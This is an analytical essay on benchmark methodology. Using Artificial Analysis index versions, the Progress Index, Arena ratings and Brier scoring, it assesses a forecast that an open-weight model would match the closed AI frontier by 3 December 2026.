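The first scores looked promising for the forecast, which had six weeks left. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi at 55, and three other closed models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) at 53. Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi's weights by 4 November. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page labelled it a proprietary model.

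When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 four days later, it called Kimi the top open-weights model but noted that the weights were not out yet. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were the best models whose weights the public could already download. Both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. Counting Kimi as open before its weights were released narrowed the gap with Opus 5.5 to 12 points. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, raising the top score among downloadable models by 14 points that day, though Kimi was not a new model.

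Version 5 was the last of several changes to the index in 2026.

| Version | Date | Added or upgraded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | AA-Omniscience, GDPval-AA, CritPt | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | 7 September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

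Version 4.1, which yaroslavvb used in June, had nine tests, and none of them was still in the index unchanged by November. The weights also changed between versions 4.1 and 5. Terminal-Bench fell from 16% of the index to 10%, AA-Omniscience rose from 12% to 15%, and CritPt rose from 6% to 10%. The weight on private test sets or withheld answers rose from about 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.

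Old scores therefore mean little without a version number. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), written in July, gave Kimi K3 57 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, which uses version 4.3.2, gave it 44. In November, Doubleword's home page still listed GLM-5.3 at 44.8, which must come from an older version, since the model scores 32 on version 5.

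A forecaster in June had good reason to expect something like this, because version 4.0 had cut the top score from 73 to 50 in January, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) had said on 4 September that it had been building version 5 for months and would raise the private share again, which makes the release of version 5 four days after Kimi's best result less suspicious. Terminal-Bench-Science and an earlier edition of FrontierCode were also on Kimi's own page on 23 October, marked as new and not yet part of the index.

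### Where the twelve points come from

Each test's share of the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. The weights and "private" labels below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, and most of the scores come from its announcement. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a news report on the Chinese site DoNews. That score is consistent with the announcement, which lists 28% as the best open-weight result on that test.

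| Test | Weight | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | no | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | no | at most 67% | 67% | zero or less |
| AA-Briefcase (15%), AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 40% | all except GDP.pdf | | | about 0.5 or a little more |

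The last row is 12 minus the sum of the other rows. It could be a point higher or lower because the published totals of 58 and 46 are rounded. Kimi has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so that test can only narrow the gap.

Comparing Kimi with the best score on each test can accidentally give a larger answer, because no single model has all of those scores. The announcement, for example, illustrates the Terminal-Bench-Science gap with GPT-6 Astra's 63%, the best score on that test.

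The Terminal-Bench-Science figure is also inexact. The test has 70 research tasks from five areas of science, and each model attempts each task three times. With 210 attempts, a score near 60% has a standard error of a little over three points, so the test contributes 3.8 points, give or take 0.7. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard, which runs closed models inside their developers' own software, lists Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Astra at 68.1%. These scores are four or five points above Artificial Analysis's results for the same models.

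The top four tests in the table make up half the index. They are either new in version 5 or heavily changed, and Kimi trails on them by an average of 23 points. The other five were already in version 4.3 (AA-Omniscience was lightly revised), and Kimi trails on them by an average of about one point. Nearly all of the twelve-point gap therefore comes from the tests Artificial Analysis added or heavily changed in October.

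Part of Kimi's 16-point gap behind Opus 5.5 on CritPt comes from the choice of questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, and scored models on the remaining 40. If Kimi can also solve those 30, the gap on the full set would be only 9 points. Removing easy questions makes a test better at separating the leading models, but it also widens the gaps between their scores.

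Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions of the index, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50, and Kimi fell from 55 to 46. A uniformly harder index would have lowered all four scores, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change.

### Cleaner tests or a different target

杨 thinks developers had inflated open models' scores by preparing them for public question banks, and that the new private tests corrected this. If that is right, Kimi was never close, even when the index showed a three-point gap.

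The best support for this reading comes from coding benchmarks. Kimi leads every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, but trails Opus 5.5 by more than 20 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private. CAISI found a similar contrast for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. An older public edition of Terminal-Bench also makes open models look better than they are. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*, Kimi K3 scores 80.9% and the newer Opus 5.5 scores 87.6%.

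The two coding tests also differ in what they measure. Terminal-Bench checks whether a task was completed. FrontierCode, made by the coding-agent company Cognition, asks for a change to a real open-source project and grades whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Code that works can still fail because it changes too much or ignores the project's style, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, scored only 25.7%, level with Kimi. The results were similar on a test outside the index, a set of 60 engineering judgement tasks described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages. Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% and Astra 31.1%, while Kimi, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder all scored between 16% and 17%. On both tests, Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of nearly every other developer, whether or not it publishes its weights.

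The tests that carried over from version 4.3 fit 杨's reading even less well. By weight, 70% of that half of the index is private, yet Kimi almost ties with Opus 5.5 there. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, also did well on private work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that it was second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1543 to Fable's 1574. If private questions were enough to reveal open models' weaknesses, Kimi should have fallen behind in September, when the private share doubled.

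The alternative explanation is that version 5 shifted the index towards science and difficult agent work, where Kimi really is weaker. Kimi's result on HLE-Diamond fits this explanation better than contamination, because Kimi trails by 31 points even though the test is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which is public and which every developer has had time to study. A plausible cause of the weakness is that the extra post-training behind K3.1 Pro had brought much smaller gains in physics and general knowledge than in coding and office work.

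Closed models also differ widely on the new science test. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on version 4.3, but on Snorkel AI's leaderboard they score 68% and 40%. In the first results from the test's makers at Terminal-Bench, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top two places in every field except engineering, where Grok 4.6 tied for second. A test that spreads closed models this widely will also leave most open models far behind the leader. Not every change in version 5 hurt open models, though, because it dropped GDPval-AA, on which Mozilla had found the widest gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

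The second reading explains more of the twelve points, but Terminal-Bench-Science makes the division less clear. Artificial Analysis doesn't mark it private because its tasks are public. But the test was only months old in October, and developers had had little time to train for it, so it was almost as well protected as a private one. Some of its 3.8 points could reflect an advantage that Kimi had on familiar tests and lost on this unfamiliar one.

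To separate the two explanations, someone could write new private questions to the same specification as a retired public test, such as SciCode, and give both sets to Kimi and Opus 5.5. If Kimi fell further behind on the new set, it had gained from the public questions. If the gap stayed the same, the kind of task must be responsible. Artificial Analysis has already made a smaller version of this experiment possible by releasing a public subset with AA-Omniscience v1.1, calibrated so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private set. A model that later scores noticeably higher on the public questions has probably trained on them.

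Terminal-Bench-Science is a slower way to test 杨's explanation. The explanation will look stronger if open models catch up on the benchmark's public tasks in 2027 but not on comparable private ones.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5. Artificial Analysis says the index puts language models on one scale that stays consistent over time, so people can compare models released years apart. According to 杨, it covers major models since November 2022 and draws on the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory.

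Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula in a fuller form than the one CAISI uses. A model with ability C, taking a test of difficulty D, has an expected score of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises with ability. Epoch AI's examples are WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

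The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model, A, took only test X, a new model, C, took only the harder test Y, and a third model, B, took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 113.9 |
| C | not taken | 60% | 126.4 |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = (1/α) × ln(p / (1 − p)). Model A scored 50% on X, so its ability equals the difficulty of X, and both can be set at 100. Model B scored 80% on X, so its ability is 10 × ln(0.8/0.2), or 13.9 points, above the difficulty of X. It scored 30% on Y, so its ability is 8.5 points below the difficulty of Y, which is therefore 122.3. Model C scored 60% on Y, so its ability is 4.1 points above the difficulty of Y.

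On the common scale, C is 26 points ahead of A, although their raw scores, 60% on Y and 50% on X, look similar. C would be expected to score about 93% on X, and A about 10% on Y. The gap and both expected scores depend on B, the only link between the two tests.

Real data have many such links, and they never agree perfectly. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once and gives each model a range as well as a central estimate. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about how far a model's ability is from a test's difficulty. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach and used the resulting series for simple forecasts of future capabilities.

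Because the estimates depend on one another, a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. If correcting the grading of test Y raised B's score from 30% to 35%, Y would look easier, and C would drop from 126.4 to 124.1. This probably explains why Artificial Analysis showed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 341 on the Progress Index in November and 337 in December. That four-point drop is small compared with Kimi's 14-point lead in November over the next open model, Tencent's Hy4. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and the two models below them were only a point apart from one another, and among models that close, a revision of this size can change which one counts as a record.

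The method can also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI switched its index to a new statistical model, partly to get better estimates of uncertainty.

Freezing old scores avoids such revisions. In *the ai progress number that always*, datamager applies item response theory to four generations of Artificial Analysis data, holds every published score fixed, and fits new models and tests around them. The scale sets OpenAI's o1 at 1200. In summer 2026, Kimi K3 scored 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900. At datamager's two estimates of frontier progress, 302 and 519 points a year, that 54-point gap equals 1.2 to 2.1 months of progress. Frozen scores make a forecast easier to settle, but an error in an early score is never corrected and affects every model placed after it.

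Neither kind of scale removes the disagreement over version 5. Item response theory reduces all of a model's abilities to one number. The common scale corrects for how hard the tests are but not for which subjects they cover. Kimi is the best model on one terminal benchmark and far behind on another. Kimi's estimate will tend to fall if Artificial Analysis adds more science tests, and to rise if it adds more tests like Terminal-Bench 4.0.

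*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that one point may not represent the same amount of ability all along such a scale. This matters when measuring score gaps or growth rates, but much less for Dborin's forecast, because stretching the scale changes neither the order of the models nor the time lag.

### Choosing the version in advance

The simplest rule is to name the index version in use when the forecast is made, so that the target doesn't change. But somebody has to keep running that version. Artificial Analysis has moved five of the nine tests in version 4.1 to its list of legacy evaluations, along with the original editions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. A forecaster who insisted on version 4.1 would have needed to test every important model released that autumn, and would have relied partly on GPQA, which is saturated.

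Using whichever version is current on the day takes no extra work, but a testing firm's schedule can then decide the result. That schedule is hard to predict. In the summer, datamager estimated that τ³-Banking and SciCode would stay useful past 2028, but Artificial Analysis dropped τ³-Banking in September and SciCode in October.

A successor rule is the better compromise. For a forecast like Dborin's, it could have read:

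1. Use version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index for as long as Artificial Analysis publishes scores for new models on it.
2. After that, use whatever scale Artificial Analysis uses for its own chart of open and proprietary models over time. If it has none, use the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Take every score from the same version, at the highest effort setting published for each model.
4. Save a copy of the scores on the day, and ignore later revisions.

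The second step would have worked even though the Progress Index didn't exist in June. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page now uses the Progress Index for that chart and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. The third step prevents someone from comparing Kimi K3's July score of 57 with a closed model's November score. It also fixes the effort setting, which matters more in version 5 than before. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which would put it 11 points below Kimi.

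A new version can also help a forecaster judge how much to trust a trend. Around a changeover, many models have scores on both the old and new versions of the index, so anyone can calculate the lag twice. The difference between the two results is an error that a confidence interval fitted to only one version won't include. Dborin could have made this comparison in June, when the index changed from version 3 to version 4.0, using the models that Artificial Analysis had scored on both.

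## Judging the forecast on 3 December 2026

The forecast failed on the plainest reading, because the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model. But Dborin's post had no resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, so a reader who wants to defend the headline can choose a looser meaning for nearly every word in it.

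### The best open and closed models that day

Raschka published the most direct comparison on 3 December, using the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot put Kimi's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 4 November (5 November in China). It grew to 93 days because no open model scored higher in the next 29 days.

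Even an open model that tied with Fable 5.2 would have had a lag of about three weeks, the time since Fable's release.

Raschka also gives the lag at release for some earlier open models. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days is the shortest of the four, but only by a week. Four selected flagship models are too few to establish a trend, but the lag doesn't appear to have shrunk reliably since summer 2024.

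The 93-day figure combines the 64 days Kimi took to reach the level of a closed American model with the 29 days since its weights came out. The next day, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) incorrectly reported 93 days as the time Kimi took to reach that level.

On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi was further from the top. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave it 46 points, 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. In mid-November PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65, which would put Kimi 19 points behind. But EconoTimes put the December gap at 11 or 12 points. That matches Kimi's distance from the October leaders, so EconoTimes had probably not counted Fable 5.2.

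Kimi's lag on version 5 on 3 December was at least as long as Raschka's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives that model 50 points, so a closed model had passed Kimi's 46 by the beginning of September. If an earlier closed model scores 46 or more, the lag was longer than 93 days.

### What Arena's voters preferred

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported the standings for 16 to 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, at 22nd with 1488, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482.

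These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two models are d points apart, the lower-rated one should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 45 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it should win about 44% of their contests, a difference that a typical voter would barely notice.

The lag is much larger in time, because Arena ratings rise slowly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, has 1503 points, so a closed model had passed Kimi K3's level nearly ten months before 3 December, if not earlier.

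The gap in points had not narrowed since the forecast either. FutureSearch's *open weight llm overtaking closed weight* (2026) records that in mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 led Arena with 1507 points and the top open model, GLM-5.1, had 1471, a gap of 36. In November, Kimi K3 trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 39 points.

Arena measures preference, which isn't the same as ability. Fable 5.2 was only seventh in the November standings, although it led the Intelligence Index. Arena's agent ranking relies less on taste. It is based on signs from real working sessions, such as users confirming that a task is finished, complaints, corrections and failed commands. In early November, according to ITHome, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 13th on it and first among open models. By 22 November it had fallen to 24th, behind Tencent's Hy4. Its score was 3.9% above the average model, and Fable 5.2's was 27.4% above.

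### Amazon Ergo

If the title is about a release, the nearest candidate is Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model built in-house. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon published the weights on 1 December, two days before Dborin's date.

When Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit, introduced Ergo, he said that the frontier was a mixture of capability, speed and cost rather than intelligence alone, and that Ergo offered a "frontier-leading combination", according to ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*.

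On capability alone, Ergo was not close to the frontier. Raschka lists it at 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. Kimi scored 14 points higher than Ergo.

Amazon's own tests point to a similar lag. The company tried Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design, and kept the data for those tasks out of training. DeSantis said Ergo outperformed every open-weight model Amazon tested, as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which he called the previous generation. Opus 4.8 was about six months old by then.

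Business Standard reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on one internal software engineering test, FMR-Bench, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon designed the test and had an interest in the result, so Ergo's lead over Kimi needs outside confirmation. The finding that Ergo trailed the closed models is more convincing, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate that gap.

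DeSantis has a better case on speed and price. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it ran at 77 tokens a second and cost $2 and $10. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. But Ergo's speed comes partly from Amazon's own Trainium3 chips. Companies that download the weights and run them on other hardware don't get that benefit, so part of DeSantis's "combination" is available only from Amazon.

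Ergo's licence lets people run, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that the licence also restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Most firms that use Ergo for their own work can ignore this limit, but it matters to companies that host open models for paying customers, as Doubleword does, if their revenue is above the threshold.

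The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people may use a system for any purpose, so Ergo doesn't meet it. Artificial Analysis counts models as open weights even when their licences put conditions on commercial use, and labels them "Commercial Use Restricted".

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its size limits its openness in practice. ITHome puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is still too large for any ordinary computer to run.

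### Four terms with two readings each

The title has three ambiguous terms: "frontier", "open source" and "released". It also implies a fourth, because a model counts as frontier only if it matches some other model, and Dborin doesn't say how closely. The table gives a strict and a loose reading of each term. The last column shows what happens to the forecast if that term is read strictly and the other three loosely.

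| Term | Strict reading | Loose reading | Forecast if only this term is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | the best model the public can use | any leading closed laboratory's flagship that autumn | arguable |
| Matching | an equal or higher overall score | an equal or higher score on one respected test | arguable |
| Open source | meets the Open Source Initiative's definition | anyone can download the weights | false |
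| Released | weights first public on 3 December | weights public by 3 December | false |

The first "arguable" rests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi had the best result of any model in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. The second depends on which version of the Intelligence Index is used. Kimi beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon 55 to 53 on version 4.3 but lost 50 to 46 on version 5.

Four terms in the forecast can each be read strictly or loosely, which gives sixteen combinations. The forecast is false under thirteen of them and arguable under two. Under the remaining one, where all four terms are read loosely, it is clearly true because Kimi was downloadable by 3 December and had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a respected test.

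That combination is too generous to be useful. Moonshot's comparison, which ITHome reproduces, covers dozens of tests, and a strong model will come first on some of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on one coding test, DeepSWE, scoring 77.0 against their 74.2, 74.1 and 67.4. It would therefore count as a frontier model too, even though it trails Opus 5.5 by 26 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

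The strict reading of "released", under which the model had to come out on 3 December itself, is unreasonably hard to satisfy. Open-weight models had been setting records on Epoch AI's index about every 53 days, so the chance of a new record on any particular day was about one in 53, and the chance of one that also matched the closed frontier was lower. Developers upload new weights every day, and some open model almost certainly appeared on 3 December, but none is known to have displaced Kimi. Raschka still ranked Kimi first that morning, US time, and EconoTimes was still using Kimi and Ergo to represent open models in the early hours of 4 December.

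In the body of the post, Dborin uses "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably, writes "around" 3 December where the title has "on", and bases the date on a composite score. This suggests that Dborin meant "open source" and "released" loosely and the other two terms strictly. On that reading, the forecast was that a downloadable model would score at least as high as the best closed one by about 3 December, which was false on the day. Dborin also mentions Christmas, which was still three weeks away, but an open model would have had to gain 31 points on the Progress Index by then to match the best closed one.

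### The forecast on its own index

Dborin's line came from the Intelligence Index, so it seems fair to test the forecast on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3, the last version before the October overhaul.

When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 on 7 September, the best closed models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with 53 points each. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* page gives a score of 58 to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September. If Opus 5.5 was the first closed model to reach 55, Kimi's lag was 43 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 72 days on 3 December. If another closed model reached 55 between 7 and 22 September, both lags would be at most two weeks longer.

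These lags are 21 days shorter than Raschka's because Kimi scored two points more than Fable 5.1 on version 4.3, so its lag runs from the release of Opus 5.5. On the Progress Index, Kimi was no better than Fable 5.1, so its lag there runs from 1 September.

Version 4.3 also provides the best case for the forecast. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 31 days after the release of Opus 5.5, which was still the top closed model. Kimi's lag on Dborin's measure was 31 days, the same as if it had scored 58 and tied with Opus 5.5. It could have had a shorter lag only by overtaking every closed model.

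But Kimi was still three points behind, and nobody could download it yet. By the time Moonshot published the weights, Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4.3 with version 5. Fable 5.2 came out the following week and raised the closed frontier again.

### Zero months or five

Dborin's post contains two forecasts for December. The line on the Intelligence Index gave a lag of zero, and the flat average over eighteen benchmarks gave just under five months, or roughly 150 days. The table shows how far each forecast was from Kimi's measured lag.

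| Index | Date | Measured lag | Error of the zero forecast | Error of the five-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | 4 November | 43 days | 43 days | 107 days |
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | 3 December | 72 days | 72 days | 78 days |
| Progress Index | 4 November | 64 days | 64 days | 86 days |
| Progress Index | 3 December | 93 days | 93 days | 57 days |

On the Progress Index, zero was the better forecast on the day Kimi's weights came out, but five months was better by 3 December. The lag passed the halfway point of 75 days on 15 November because open developers had gone eleven days without releasing a better model. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, zero was still slightly closer on 3 December, though an error of a few days in the date when a closed model first reached 55 would reverse that.

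The comparison is also a poor test of the five-month figure, which averaged eighteen series and was never a forecast for a single index. A proper test would repeat the whole calculation with December's scores, but Artificial Analysis has stopped running several of the benchmarks. Other evidence from the autumn suggests that five months was about right, or too short, for many kinds of work. Epoch AI's tests gave lags of six to seven months, and the lag on Arena was nearly ten months.

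A forecast that the lag would stay at GLM-5.2's 103 days is more accurate on 3 December than either of Dborin's figures. It is off by 10 days on the Progress Index and by 31 days on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index.

### A version that could be scored

These errors grade the predicted lag. They don't grade the forecaster's confidence, which is what matters to someone deciding how much to stake on a prediction. The usual tool for that is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

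(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The formula rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is q, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

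which is smallest when p = q. Claiming more or less confidence than one has makes the expected score worse.

Dborin's forecast has no Brier score because it gives no probability (p), and without resolution criteria it has no agreed outcome (o) either. Any p has to come from the reader. If o is 0, a reader who takes the headline as a certainty could set p at 1 and give Dborin the worst possible score. Another who takes everything after "Except" as a retraction could set p at 0.05 and get 0.0025, which is close to perfect.

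FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, has a question on the same subject that is much easier to settle: whether an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027. The 25% threshold rules out a lead that lasts only until the next closed release, and "single" excludes ties. However, the answer could depend on which leaderboard counts as "major", since the Intelligence Index and Arena had different leaders in November.

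Dborin could have asked this in June: *At the end of 3 December 2026 in London, will any open-weight model have a score at least as high as every closed model's?* The question would need a few rules:

1. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its full weights by the deadline. Limits on commercial use, like Ergo's, don't disqualify it.
2. A closed model counts only if the general public can use it by the deadline. Models for approved customers, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are excluded.
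3. The scores come from version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index or, if Artificial Analysis has dropped it, from the scale that the successor rule selects.
4. Each model's highest published score counts, and equal published scores are a match.
5. Artificial Analysis has 30 days after the deadline to test models that came out just before it. If it publishes no scores in that time, the question is void.

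The last rule is there because testers need time. An open model released on the evening of 3 December might have beaten Fable 5.2 without anyone knowing until the following week.

On the scores Raschka reported, the answer is no, by 337 to 368. A forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance in June would score 0.01, and one who trusted the line and said 90% would score 0.81.

A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so it helps to ask several about the length of the lag. Suppose that in June two people each gave probabilities that the lag on 3 December would be under 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. One expected the lag to keep falling along the trend line and gave 90% for each threshold, while the other expected it to stay at five months and gave 10% for each.

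On the Progress Index the lag was 93 days, so only the last of the four events happened. The believer in the line scores 0.81 three times and 0.01 once, an average of 0.61. The believer in five months averages 0.21, which is clearly better. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index the lag was 72 days, so a second event, a lag under 90 days, also happened. Both people then average 0.41, so they tie.
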